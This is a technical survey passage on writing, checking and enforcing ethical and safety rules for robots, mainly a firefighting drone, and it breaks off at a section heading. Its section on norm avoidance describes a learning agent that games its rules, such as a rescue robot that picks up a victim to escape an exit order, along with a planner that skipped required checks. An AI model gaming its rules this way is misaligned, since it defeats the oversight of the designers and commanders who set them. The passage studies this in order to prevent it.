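when CameraStart then SoundAlarm unless personNearby then GoHome unless temperature > 35

Read aloud, it means: "When the camera starts, sound the alarm. If a person is nearby, go home instead. But if the air is hotter than 35°C, this rule requires nothing." Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that a loud alarm is antisocial close to a person, who is probably a firefighter. They take a temperature above 35°C as a sign of fire, which matters more than a bystander's privacy. The rule has these results:

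| Air temperature | Nobody nearby | Somebody nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 35°C or below | Sound the alarm | Go home |
| Above 35°C | No duty | No duty |

A drone that followed only Rule 4 would therefore be required to sound its alarm only when nobody was near enough to be warned. Getir Yaman and colleagues present Rule 4 as a different view from Rules 1 and 2, but they put all four rules in the same list. At 40°C with somebody nearby, Rule 4 allows the drone to film without sounding the alarm, but Rule 2 still requires the alarm. Rule 3 then stops the drone from returning home for five minutes. A defeater cancels only the rule it belongs to, so every rule that needs an exception for fires must include its own.

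### Two meanings of "unless"

Mirani points out that a chain of "unless" clauses has two possible readings, and that researchers use both. Getir Yaman and colleagues' software checks the last "unless" clause first, so it ignores the rest of Rule 4 if the air is above 35°C. In the other reading, the temperature clause is an exception only to the duty to go home. The readings differ when the air is hot and nobody is nearby, because only the second still requires the alarm. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates SLEEC rules into ordinary logic, and the translation, as Mirani presents it, follows the second reading. Moving Rule 4 from one program to the other could therefore change what the drone does even if the rule's wording stayed the same.

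Some translations treat "unless" as "or", so "sound the alarm unless a person is nearby" becomes "the alarm sounds or a person is nearby". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) argues that this fails when a rule has two exceptions, such as a nearby person and heat, because the rule can then be written in two ways that aren't equivalent. "Alarm or person or heat" lets the drone stay silent if either exception holds, while "(alarm or person) and (alarm or heat)" lets it stay silent only if both hold. At 40°C with nobody nearby, a silent drone satisfies the first formula but violates the second.

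### How the drone runs out of permitted actions

To check the rules, the software translates them into tock-CSP, a formal language for processes that unfold in time. Each "tock" here marks one second. The software treats each rule as the set of event sequences it allows. For example, Rule 3 allows "alarm, 300 tocks, go home" but not "alarm, 10 tocks, go home".

Getir Yaman and colleagues then add another rule, RuleA:

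when BatteryCritical and temperature < 25 then GoHome within 1 minute

They reason that a drone with no fire nearby should save itself for later work, whereas one near a fire should carry on even if this exhausts its battery. RuleA conflicts with Rule 3 in this sequence:

| Time | Event | RuleA | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The battery becomes critical at 20°C | Go home by second 60 | No restriction |
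| 13 seconds | The drone sounds its alarm | Go home by second 60 | Don't go home before second 313 |
| 60 seconds | 47 seconds have passed since the alarm | Go home now | Going home is still forbidden |

At second 60, RuleA requires the drone to go home before any more time passes, but Rule 3 forbids it from going home, so the drone has no permitted action.

The model checker FDR finds this conflict automatically by exploring every state the formal model can reach. It runs the two rules side by side, and an event that appears in both can happen only if both allow it. It tries different temperatures and every possible timing of the battery warning and the alarm, searching for a state in which nothing further can happen. When it finds one, it prints the sequence of events that led there.

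The exact figure of 13 seconds doesn't matter, because an alarm at any point before the drone leaves would have the same effect. An earlier alarm can be worse. If it sounded three minutes before the battery became critical, the ban would last a minute past the deadline, and the drone would have no time when it could legally leave. Since this drone's alarm sounds when its battery runs low, the conflict could arise in ordinary use.

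The conflict arises partly because GoHome is a single instant. RuleA is meant to make the drone leave in time, while Rule 3 is meant to keep it from arriving with the alarm on. A drone with a six-minute flight home could serve both purposes by leaving at once. The experts could write this into the rules if leaving and arriving were separate events.

FDR also checks for states in which time can pass but no event in the rules can happen. In another example from Getir Yaman and colleagues, the battery becomes critical when the temperature is 33°C and somebody is nearby. One rule requires the drone to go home and the other requires it to sound the alarm, neither with a deadline. The drone could do both under the plain English rules, but in the formal version each rule blocks the other's response until its own has happened, so FDR reports a conflict. That result would be correct if the two actions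 excluded each other, but a drone can sound an alarm while flying.

Rule 3 has a similar side effect. Its wording forbids only going home, but under the printed definitions nothing mentioned in Rule 3 can happen during the ban, so the rule also blocks a second alarm for five minutes.

### Redundant rules, and a design that breaks Rule 3

A rule is redundant if another rule already guarantees everything it requires. Rule 1 requires the drone to warn people, and Rule 2 requires it to warn them within two seconds, so every sequence that satisfies Rule 2 also satisfies Rule 1. FDR confirms this by checking that the sequences Rule 2 allows are a subset of those Rule 1 allows. The experts can then delete Rule 1.

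The third check tests whether a design for the drone follows the rules. Engineers draw the design as a diagram of states and transitions in a notation called RoboChart, and software translates it into tock-CSP. For each rule, FDR takes every sequence of events the drone could produce, leaves out the events that don't appear in the rule, and tests whether the rule allows what remains.

The drone in the design starts filming if the wind isn't strong and the temperature is above 35°C. Every second, it checks for people and checks its battery. It sounds the alarm if somebody is nearby and goes home if the battery becomes critical. This design satisfies Rule 2 but fails Rule 3. In FDR's counterexample, the drone starts filming in a light wind at 36°C, detects a person and sounds the alarm. One second later the battery becomes critical and the drone goes home, although Rule 3 forbids this for five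 minutes.

When a check fails, either the design or the rule may be at fault. Here the rule looks wrong, because a drone with a critical battery might not be able to stay in the air for five minutes. The experts who later reviewed the rules changed Rule 3 so that the ban applies only if the battery is charged when the alarm sounds. Getir Yaman and colleagues report that the design satisfies the new version.

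The change still doesn't fully remove the conflict with RuleA. Suppose the battery is charged when the alarm sounds but becomes critical two minutes later, at 20°C. RuleA then requires the drone to go home by minute 3, but the ban lasts until minute 5. The new condition doesn't help because the software reads the battery level only once, when the alarm triggers the rule. This weakens abort rules in general, since danger often rises after a rule has taken effect. The writer has to add a separate event for the change, such as "the battery becomes critical", and a rule that responds to it by lifting the ban, but SLEEC has no clause for lifting a ban.

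### Two temperatures for one fire

SLEEC cannot express a phrase such as "near a fire", so the experts have to replace it with something measurable. RuleA takes a temperature below 25°C to mean that there is no fire nearby, while Rule 4 takes a temperature above 35°C to mean that there is. Neither rule covers temperatures from 25°C to 35°C.

At 30°C, RuleA doesn't send a drone home when its battery is critical, in effect allowing for a fire. Rule 4 does send the drone home if it starts filming with somebody nearby, in effect ruling out a fire. The two rules don't formally contradict each other, so FDR reports no conflict. It compares 30 with 25 and 35, but the rules don't specify that both numbers are meant to indicate whether there is a fire.

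Air temperature is also a poor sign of fire. It can pass 35°C on a summer afternoon, and it may be only 20°C upwind of a burning warehouse. One expert's rule for spraying water sets the threshold at 60°C, but it also requires a confirmed fire. Somebody similarly has to decide what distance counts as "nearby" in "person nearby".

A better approach, which the language allows, would be to define one scale for all the rules, such as "fire unlikely", "fire possible" and "fire likely". The earlier treatments of vagueness offer several ways to draw the boundaries. The experts would still have to decide what the drone should do when a fire is possible, but they would notice that they had to decide.

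The checker can also hide the problem. FDR can handle only a limited range of temperatures, and Getir Yaman and colleagues give 0 to 35 as an example. With that range, the temperature would never exceed 35, so the check would never reach the fire exception in Rule 4.

### Rules from five experts

To evaluate the method, Getir Yaman and colleagues asked five people to write rules for the drone and for a robot that helps a disabled person to dress. Their fields included law, ethics, psychology and engineering. They worked alone at first and then negotiated. The researchers added their own sample rules and ran the checks:

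| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules checked | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicting pairs | 8 | 3 |
| Redundant pairs | 22 | 6 |
| Rules left after corrections | 9 | 16 |
| Rules compared with the design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules the design broke | 1 | 1 |

The experts agreed that every reported conflict and redundancy was real. They and the researchers also checked by hand for any the software had missed, but the paper does not report how many they found. The drone's rules had so many redundant pairs because the drone has few functions and most participants wrote similar rules. Most of the dressing robot's conflicts arose when different experts wrote the same rule but used different names for the same ability.

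Only two of the nine remaining rules concerned abilities that the modelled drone had, so comparing the rules with the design was a small test. The design satisfied the revised Rule 3 but broke the other rule, under which a drone with a critical battery should go home unless somebody is nearby and the temperature is above a set maximum, in which case it should sound the alarm. The modelled drone goes home without checking for people again. The fault here is in the design, which the engineers would have to change.

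The dressing robot broke a rule that gives a user who abandons a dressing two minutes to agree to another attempt before the robot calls for support. Its designer had also required the robot to call for support within one minute if the user fell. If the user fell and then abandoned the dressing, the robot couldn't meet both time limits, so a domain expert agreed to relax the one-minute deadline.

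The experts found the SLEEC language easy to use but ran into three restrictions. A response can't combine two actions, times must be numbers rather than phrases such as "in a few minutes", and every ban needs a time limit. The time limit prevents a rule from disabling the drone permanently, but it doesn't suit many bans. For example, a firefighter should stay out of a building until it is clear, which may take ten minutes or a day, but SLEEC can express only a fixed period.

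### Checking the whole set at once

The York software compares rules two at a time. The experts liked this because problems in a long list can be overwhelming. But some problems depend on three or more rules. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, give an abstract example that could apply to the drone like this:

- When you confirm a fire, inform bystanders within 5 minutes.
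- When you inform bystanders, sound the alarm within 5 minutes.
- When you confirm a fire, don't sound the alarm for 10 minutes.

The last two rules can conflict if the drone happens to inform bystanders soon after confirming a fire. With the first rule added, they conflict at every confirmed fire.

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that checks all the rules together. Four people from different disciplines evaluated it on real cases. Besides conflicts and redundancies, the tool looks for rule sets that are insufficient, meaning they allow something the experts have listed as a concern, or over-restrictive, meaning they rule out something the machine is meant to do.

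The care robot's rule is to call emergency support within four minutes of finding its user on the floor, but not to call for four minutes if the user doesn't assent. An unconscious user can't assent, so the robot wouldn't call for the person who most needs help. Because the rule doesn't contradict itself, the tool can find the flaw only if somebody has stated that the robot should be able to call for an unresponsive person. Calinescu and colleagues correct the rule by applying the ban only if the user is responsive. This requires the robot to detect whether the user is responsive. A rescue robot that asked victims for permission before moving them would need the same exception.

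The same rule conflicts with a duty to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the user falls and declines help, and a smoke alarm goes off a minute later, the call is due by minute 3 but banned until minute 4. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict, but a refusal then blocks the call for only a minute, even when there is no smoke. A defeater that lifts the ban when there is smoke would have removed the conflict and kept the longer ban in other cases.

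Eliciting rules more carefully makes automatic checks more necessary. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, two experts working without guidance wrote 19 rules for a health app, with no conflicts or redundancies. Two others followed a systematic method for a dementia-care robot and wrote 57 rules, with 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. The pairs then swapped systems and used both the method and an automatic checker. They produced 28 and 26 rules with no remaining problems, but this took at least twice as long as the systematic method alone. The numbers are only a rough guide because each group had two people and the groups worked on different systems.

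### A drone in a forest

The University of Toronto's *ASPEN (Autonomous Systems for Forest Protection)* lists the rules for a drone that monitors forests and the corrections stakeholders made after the checks. Several of the rules require the drone to withhold or abort an action. It may not take off if it is damaged or low on battery, and it must leave private land if it strays there. It must return home if flying conditions are unsafe and land if they are dangerous.

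One rule forbids the drone to take off on Indigenous land unless a land treaty is in place, in which case it must take off. Another forbids a damaged drone to take off. A damaged drone on treaty land is therefore both required and forbidden to take off. As in the earlier closed-airspace example, the mistake is writing a permission as an obligation, since a treaty should only make takeoff permissible. The stakeholders merged the two rules into one that forbids takeoff if the drone is on Indigenous land without a treaty, is damaged, or is low on battery or storage, but at first they kept the obligation to take off under a treaty.

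They then found that the merged rule still allowed a takeoff in dangerous flying conditions, which was one of their listed concerns. Their next version added that case and dropped the duty to take off. The original rules also allowed the drone to delete pictures without telling its keeper, another of their concerns, so the stakeholders added a rule to inform the keeper and another to log the deletion.

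The checks also found that a rule to inform the keeper about damage was redundant, because a second rule already requires grounding a damaged drone and a third requires informing the keeper whenever the drone is grounded. Comparing the rules in pairs would not have shown this.

The forest rules still leave much to judgement. "Environment dangerous" is either true or false, and a comment explains it as "Bad weather, dangerous terrain ahead, etc". The four levels of flying conditions range from "dangerous" to "ideal" but give no figures for wind or visibility. The published rules also define a measure called "store", but the original takeoff ban tests "storage". Similar naming mismatches caused conflicts for the dressing robot.

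### What language models add

Checkers normally treat the names in rules as unrelated labels. If one rule mutes notifications when the battery is low and another sends the user a warning, a checker finds no conflict, because nothing in the rules connects muting with warning. Feng and colleagues asked a language model to suggest such connections. Their program removed suggestions that contradicted each other, and an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist reviewed the rest.

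The program produced 103 connections across nine systems, and a majority of the reviewers accepted 53 of them. Adding these to the rules exposed 13 more problems, all of which the reviewers considered relevant. Six of the problems were rules that would cause a conflict every time they applied. For the forest drone, the reviewers accepted 19 connections and rejected 8, and the accepted ones revealed one conflict and one redundancy. For software that helps self-driving cars give priority to emergency vehicles, they accepted 6 and rejected 19.

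The reviewers co-wrote the paper but took no part in developing the method. About half of ChatGPT's suggestions were wrong, so human review was essential. A false connection can make rules appear to conflict when they don't, and the experts might then delete a good rule to resolve the conflict. The experiment took place in 2024, and a current model might make fewer mistakes.

The model in this experiment didn't draft any rules. Calinescu and colleagues describe another tool in which a language model helps people understand and resolve the problems that the York software finds. Letting a model write the rules would be riskier, because a badly chosen rule can pass every consistency check.

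Mirani extended FRET, a NASA tool for writing requirements in structured English, to translate SLEEC rules without a language model. The extended tool turns the rules into temporal logic and into a program that works out which duties apply. It does not yet support time limits, and every duty takes effect immediately, so it cannot yet represent the conflict between RuleA and Rule 3, which depends entirely on timing.

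### Limits of the checks

The checks take longer with more rules and longer deadlines. The dressing robot's 21 rules form 210 pairs, but only 49 pairs have anything in common and so need checking. With the original deadlines, all the conflict and redundancy checks took less than 40 minutes. When Getir Yaman and colleagues made every deadline eight times longer, the redundancy check on the 49 pairs didn't finish within six hours. Every extra second adds new states, because each measure can change its value in that second. A 12-hour ban on entering a flooded area lasts 43,200 seconds. Counting in longer steps would help, but a single two-second deadline, such as the one in Rule 2, would keep the steps short.

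The checks also assume that every measure is available and correct. If smoke hides a person from the camera, the drone films without a warning, and the formal model cannot represent the mistake. Getir Yaman and colleagues plan to add probabilities to the language.

*The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) is a tutorial for engineers on everything from eliciting rules to checking a design. It mentions emergency response as a field that needs such rules, but its worked example is again a dressing robot.

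Computation cannot establish that a consistent set of rules is a good one. The easiest way to remove a conflict is to delete a rule, and an empty set has no conflicts. Calinescu and colleagues consider it an open problem how experts can tell when they have enough rules and exceptions, and *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* calls for an ethical review of the whole system even when its rules are precise. RuleA needs such a review because it lets a drone near a fire keep working until its battery is empty, and the drone may then fall on somebody. A whole-set checker could detect this risk only if an expert had listed it as a concern.

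## Enforcing rules during a mission

Runtime enforcement makes a drone follow its rules during a mission, which checking the rules beforehand doesn't do. A program repeatedly reads the sensors, converts the readings into the conditions that the rules mention, and derives which actions are now required or forbidden. It then allows the drone's next action, blocks it, or replaces it with another.

### From sensor readings to orders

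*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents such a loop for SLEEC rules, called SLEEC@run.time. It wraps around a robot's existing software and has three main parts. The *monitor* turns sensor data into conditions, such as whether somebody is nearby. The *enforcer* passes these conditions to a formal model of the rules, which returns the actions that are due, with any delays or deadlines. The *executor* breaks each action into tasks and sends them to the robot, whose own software carries them out in place of its planned actions.

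The formal model is an abstract state machine, a set of instructions of the form "if these conditions hold, set these values". It can define terms that the rules use, such as "too warm" for any room at 26°C or above. The model is separate from the robot's program, so an administrator can upload new rules while the robot is working. In the middle of a search, a fire department could add a duty to report gas readings without changing the navigation software.

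De Sanctis and colleagues count a situation as acceptable when no rule calls for action, provided that the rules are complete. The program cannot check whether they are complete, because it gets the same empty list of duties when all is well as when a needed rule is missing.

SLEEC@run.time also replaces actions more easily than it blocks them, because it outputs only actions to perform. The rule syntax has no "not" for responses, so a ban must be written as a named action, such as "do not wake up the user". This limitation matters for the firefighting drone.

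### A drone starts filming

GSSI Robotics' *Firefighter Scenario* applies the system to the drone whose rules the York researchers checked for conflicts. It includes the code and a record of one evaluation, with these inputs:

| Condition | Value |
|---|---|
| Camera starts | Yes |
| Person nearby | Yes |
| Temperature | 10°C |
| Battery critical | No |
| Alarm ringing | No |
| Wind | Strong |

The output obliges the drone to go home but not to sound its alarm. This follows from Rule 4, which requires the drone to sound its alarm when filming starts, or to go home instead if somebody is nearby. The exception for temperatures above 35°C doesn't apply because the temperature is 10°C. RuleA, which sends a drone home when its battery is critical, doesn't apply either, and no rule covers wind.

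The evaluation took 40.33 milliseconds. That figure leaves out the time a real drone would need to recognise a person and turn round.

The drone leaves without warning the person it has started to film, although Rules 1 and 2 both require a warning. The published program runs only Rule 4 and RuleA. According to a comment in the code, Rules 1 and 2 are redundant, but they are redundant with each other, so the program should keep one of them. If Rule 2 had been active, the drone would have had to sound its alarm within two seconds as well as go home, and it could have done both.

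The code also uses the second reading of "unless" described earlier, so at 40°C with nobody nearby it requires an alarm that the York software would not.

### A ban that became an order

Rule 3 forbids the drone to go home within five minutes of sounding its alarm. In GSSI Robotics' code, the same rule creates an obligation to go home *after* five minutes. The two versions treat the drone's behaviour differently:

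| What the drone does after its alarm | Original Rule 3 | Published code |
|---|---|---|
| Flies home at minute 2 | Violation | Nothing forbids it |
| Flies home once five minutes have passed | Complies | Complies |
| Stays at the fire until minute 20 | Complies | Violation |

The original rule forbids the drone from flying home within five minutes, so that its alarm doesn't disturb people at the base, and then lets it return or stay. The translated rule would make the drone leave a fire after five minutes, but wouldn't stop it from flying home earlier with its alarm on. The mistake is easy to make because "not within five minutes" sounds much like "after five minutes", and the enforcement syntax has "after" but no "not".

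The translation also hides the conflict with RuleA. In the original rules, RuleA requires the drone to go home within a minute, while Rule 3 forbids it. In the code, both rules send the drone home, but at different times. They write their times to the same field, and RuleA runs last, so "within 1 minute" would overwrite "after 5 minutes". The drone would fly home early, and the program would report no problem.

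Rule 3 is inactive in the published program, so the error didn't affect the recorded run. According to a comment in the code, the rule was left out because it conflicts with RuleA. Reactivating it would produce the wrong behaviour. The York software's checks, however thorough, wouldn't prevent this because they apply to the original rules and not to their translation.

A translation therefore needs its own tests, and tests of timed rules must cover whole sequences of events. A tester could run the code on sequences that the original rule allows or forbids. The example of the drone that stays until minute 20 would expose this error. The tester should work out the expected results from the original rule, because results based on the code would repeat its mistake.

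### Accuracy and delay

The main tests of SLEEC@run.time used nine rules for a care robot that helps patients with diabetes exercise and eat properly. De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 random combinations of conditions and listed the obligations that each should produce. The system's output matched the list every time.

A small wheeled robot supplied the simulated conditions and recorded the resulting orders, while a workstation on the same Wi-Fi network evaluated the rules. The tests are good evidence that the program applies these rules as written. They didn't cover whether a robot would perceive the conditions correctly or could carry out the orders.

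The whole loop took 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. The average delay is acceptable for a rule with a two-second deadline, since a drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel about 0.8 metres in that time. Evaluating the formal model took 1.68 milliseconds, and passing data between programs and across the network took most of the rest.

Losing the radio link is a bigger concern than speed. If the rules run on a computer outside the drone, a drone that loses its link receives no more orders. It would need a copy of the rules on board or a default action for lost contact.

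De Sanctis and colleagues also timed 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but stayed below 300 milliseconds for sets of around 300 clauses. An artificial set about the size of the largest published rule set they considered, which has 39 rules, took 15 milliseconds. A fire department is unlikely to write enough rules for evaluation time to become a problem.

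A program can also follow its rules exactly and still behave badly. Under one of the care robot's rules, when a patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient did too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead. If it has already offered encouragement, it asks what the patient wants. If the patient also has a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. The robot considers each exception only when the earlier ones apply, so a patient who completes every repetition and then reports an injury gets the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues respond that severe problems belong in the robot's main program, outside these rules.

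The same rule was demonstrated on a real humanoid robot, but that prototype doesn't yet handle delays or deadlines. Enforcing an abort rule with a deadline would require both a way to track the deadline and a robot that can act on it.

### Stopping as a form of compliance

Enforcement is hardest when every available action breaks a rule. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that stops only in that case. At each step, the agent looks for an action that it would have chosen anyway and that satisfies its norms. If there is none, it can take any other possible action that satisfies them, including waiting.

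An agent that waits is still complying with its rules, whereas a stop means that it had no way to comply. For example, an agent may be forbidden to act now but required to act at the next step, so it complies by waiting. Waiting and stopping look the same from outside because neither changes the agent's surroundings.

An agent is *weakly compliant* if every action it takes, other than stopping, satisfies the norms. By this standard, every agent in the framework complies with every set of norms, even a contradictory one, because it can always stop. *Strong compliance* also requires that the agent never has to stop.

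Van Riemsdijk and colleagues use the example of a care-home robot to show the weakness of the first standard. The family wants the robot to leave the room as soon as they come in, and the doctor wants it to hold a device as soon as she asks. If the family comes in just as the doctor asks, and the robot stops, it is weakly compliant even though it has neither left nor held the device. Stopping can keep an agent from breaking a ban, but it can't fulfil a duty to act. A fireman agent that froze when ordered to leave a burning building would therefore be weakly compliant while still inside.

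Some sets of norms never force an agent to stop:

- The norms only forbid actions, so the agent can always wait.
- The norms require actions, but only when the agent can perform them, and never two at once.
- The norms only require one action to come before another.

An example of the last kind is a rescue robot that must message the other agents before it leaves a room. It can comply by sending the message and leaving, but also by staying in the room forever. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues acknowledge this, and their framework leaves out rules requiring that something eventually happen.

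These guarantees also assume that waiting changes nothing, but a hovering drone uses up its battery and a fire keeps spreading. Suppose a drone's only norms forbid it to enter closed airspace or to land on a road. It can satisfy both by hovering over the road, but only until its battery runs out and it falls onto the road. Under the framework, this rule set is always safe because the drone can hover forever.

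The agent looks only one step ahead, which saves computation but can lead it into situations where it must stop. The drone caught between RuleA and Rule 3 reaches such a situation when its minute runs out. If "stop" meant cutting the motors, the drone would fall, so the designer still needs the kind of fallback action described earlier.

A robot may not be able to switch to even a sensible fallback immediately. De Sanctis and colleagues require a robot to be in a *quiescent* state, a stable configuration in which it can safely change its behaviour. A robot carrying a victim down a staircase might have to reach the landing first. Their measured delays don't include the time needed to reach such a state, which could be much longer than 76 milliseconds in a rescue.

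### Violations that nobody sees

A fire department can't install its enforcement program on every machine at a disaster, since some may belong to other organisations. It may have to monitor those machines and respond after a violation. Criado and Such present a method for working out what a monitor can infer when it observes only some of the actions.

Their example is the one described earlier, with a ban on moving into occupied offices. Robots 1, 2 and 3 start in offices a, d and e. Cameras cover only the corridors from b to a, c and f.

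In the first step, robot 1 moves from a to b in view of a camera. Robots 2 and 3 both move into a, but the cameras record neither move. Both robots have broken the norm, because robot 1 was in a at the start of the step.

In the second step, a camera records robot 3 moving from a to b. The monitor infers that robot 3 moved from e to a in the first step. This is an *identified* violation because the monitor can determine which action broke the norm. Robot 2 could only have moved from d to a or e, and both were occupied. The monitor can't determine which move robot 2 made, but either one broke the norm, so this is a *discovered* violation.

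Criado and Such simulated this norm in buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots, which moved at random. The monitor detected these shares of all violations:

| Corridors with cameras | Without inference | Identified with inference | Also discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

The inference is most useful when camera coverage is intermediate. With cameras in 60% of corridors, it raises the share of violations the monitor detects from 55% to 81%. These figures come from a fast approximate method, because the exact method considers every combination of unseen moves and takes too long in large buildings. The two methods gave similar results in buildings with at most ten offices and five robots.

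In the example, every robot moves at every step, which wouldn't be true in most rescues. If robot 2 could have stayed in d, the monitor could no longer conclude that it broke the norm. The monitor could still conclude that robot 3 did, because the camera recorded robot 3 leaving a. In a fire, where robots often stand still, a monitor would probably detect fewer violations than it does in this simulation.

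The method also assumes that actions always have their expected results and that only the agents change the world. If a wall had collapsed and opened a new way out of d, the monitor could wrongly infer that robot 2 broke a rule. A department should investigate such an inference before it penalises anyone.

Missing observations affect prohibitions and obligations in opposite ways. One sighting of a forbidden action proves a violation, but proving that nobody broke the ban requires knowing what every agent did. With an obligation, one sighting of the required action proves compliance, while proving a violation requires complete knowledge. After an abort order, a monitor that sees a robot leave can confirm that it obeyed. If the monitor sees nothing, the robot may have disobeyed or left by another door, and a commander would have to find out which before sending anyone in after it.

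### Agents that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding useful results until it learns how valuable each action is in each situation. Designers can apply norms after training or during it, and Neufeld (2023) developed a method for each in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

The first method, described in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), adds a *normative supervisor* to an agent that has already learned its task. In each situation, the supervisor turns what the agent observes into a list of facts. It adds the norms as logical rules, including rules about what counts as what, and a theorem prover works out which actions comply. The supervisor removes the others, and the agent chooses from the rest.

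The filter limits the agent's options but does not change its learned values. Suppose a search drone has learned to value searching at 10, hovering at 6 and going home at 4. If a closure forbids searching, the drone will hover at the edge of the closed block, because hovering is the highest-valued option it has left. This complies with the ban but wastes battery, so the drone needs a separate duty to go home.

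Neufeld's second method trains the agent with two objectives, its original task and compliance, and penalises each violation. The drone could then learn to plan around closed airspace long before reaching it. If a designer subtracted the penalty from the task reward, a valuable enough rescue could outweigh the penalty, as in the earthquake planner. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Neufeld's method avoids this by giving compliance priority.

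An agent trained with penalties has to violate norms to learn from the penalties, so a rescue robot would have to be trained in a simulator. A new norm also requires more training, while the supervisor can apply it immediately. And as the *Pinocchio* thesis points out, penalties don't guarantee what the agent learns.

Neufeld tested both methods on simple computer games, including Pac-Man and a game about a travelling merchant, and concluded that each was effective but flawed and that they worked best together. Combining them makes sense for a rescue robot, because training could keep it away from places where it would have no good options, and the supervisor could catch violations that training failed to prevent.

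If no action complies with the norms, the supervisor picks a "lesser evil" instead of stopping. This suits an aircraft better than stopping would. One way to do it is to choose the action that violates the fewest norms, but the designer would have to rank the norms so that a minor violation didn't count as much as a serious one.

### Why Neufeld did not rely on temporal logic

One well-developed way to restrict learning agents was already to allow only behaviour that satisfies a temporal logic formula. Neufeld tested how well this handles norms by working through some examples by hand. In one, the merchant must avoid dangerous areas, but if it enters one, it must negotiate with the bandits by handing over its goods. The duty to negotiate is a contrary-to-duty obligation, like the fireman's duty to call for backup if it stays.

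A formula that requires full compliance keeps the merchant near home forever, because every route to the market passes through danger. Neufeld proves that, in simple cases like this one, the fallback duty to negotiate then has no effect, since an agent that never breaks the first rule never needs the second. A weaker formula is satisfied by either avoiding danger or negotiating. The merchant's best route then goes through both dangerous areas, even though it could avoid one of them, so the duty to avoid danger has no effect.

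The first formula would not specify what the fireman should do after staying. The second would let it stay even when it could leave, as long as it called for backup. Neither expresses the intended rule, which is that the fireman should leave if it can and call for backup only if it cannot. This is because a formula divides courses of action into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and cannot represent one violation as better than another. Neufeld designed the supervisor partly for this reason.

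Like the drone's Rule 3, the merchant's rule covers different behaviour once it is translated into a formula. The original rule forbids the merchant to cut wood from a tree if it is already carrying some. The formula describes only situations, so it represents cutting as moving from "at a tree" to "at some wood". If the next square already had loose wood in it, the formula would forbid the merchant to walk there from a tree while carrying wood.

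### Learning to get round a rule

The *Pinocchio* thesis, published in 2026, builds on Neufeld's training method and an earlier design in which several stakeholders advise an agent. In its system, π-NoCCHIO, advisers argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation, giving reasons that can cancel a norm or restore it. The thesis tests the system on simulated taxis, with norms such as bans on speeding and on stopping on the road.

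It also identifies the risk of *norm avoidance*, in which a learning agent games its norms and so behaves in ways its designer didn't intend. One way is to create a situation in which the norm no longer applies. Suppose a rescue robot must leave a building when ordered unless it is carrying a victim. If it earns rewards only inside the building, it could learn to pick somebody up whenever it expects the order and keep searching with the victim in its arms. A supervisor that checked each action separately would find no violation. The earthquake planner that skipped its checks for aftershocks avoided a norm in much the same way, but without learning.

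Avoidance can be hard to tell from ordinary work, because the robot is also supposed to pick up victims. Some of the thesis's experiments on preventing avoidance include this difficulty by giving the agent a second goal that it can reach only by passing through the situation that cancels the norm. Penalising every such cancellation would discourage the robot from rescuing people. A safer exception would let this robot stay only long enough to carry the victim out, so that picking somebody up no longer gave it more time to search.

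## Norms for teams of responders

A robot can follow all of its own rules and still spoil a rescue, for example by flying off with the only camera another crew can use. In a normative multi-agent system, where several agents interact under explicit norms, the norms must therefore also cover who may give orders, what obligations agents have to one another, and what happens when one of them fails.

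### Roles, authority and accountability

Viana and colleagues describe a framework called TAO, in which an agent that takes on a role gets the role's duties, its rights and a protocol for dealing with other roles. A drone that becomes an "aerial observer" might get a duty to send video, a right to enter closed airspace, and an instruction to report to the air coordinator.

*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) describes organisations that publish their roles and norms in machine-readable form, with an up-to-date list of who holds each role. In its example, a software agent reads the obligations of a role at a vaccination centre before accepting it. A drone arriving from another county could likewise read an aerial observer's obligations and decline the role if its camera can't see in the dark.

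The seven-part norm that Criado and colleagues use specifies who must obey, but not who issued the norm or who can lift it. That is enough for one robot with one owner. At a large flood, a fire commander, a police officer or a frightened resident might tell a drone to leave, and the drone needs a way to determine which of them has authority over it. A ban on entering a street can expire when the water falls, but a commander may need to lift it sooner, and the resident should not be able to. A norm for teams therefore needs at least two more fields, one for who issued it and one for who can lift it.

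Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2017), in *KONT*, go part of the way by writing every norm as a relationship between two parties. Their examples come from a hospital:

| Type of norm | Example | Who answers to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | In an emergency, the doctor operates | The doctor to the hospital |
| Prohibition | The doctor does not disclose health information | The doctor to the hospital |
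| Authorisation | Once the patient consents, the doctor may open the record or operate | The hospital to the doctor |

The authorisation in the last row can be violated, unlike the permissions discussed earlier. The hospital violates it if the patient has consented and the doctor still can't open the record. Similarly, a coordinator who clears a drone to enter closed airspace would have to make sure that no electronic barrier turns it back.

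Kafalı and colleagues suggest adding sanctions to their framework but don't add them. Sanctions between rescue agencies would have to fall on the agencies, because a drone has no money and a penalty affects its choices only if its program takes penalties into account. An agency that expects to pay for broken commitments has a reason to program its drones more carefully, but the payment doesn't help a crew that didn't get the video in time.

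### Choosing a plan as the water rises

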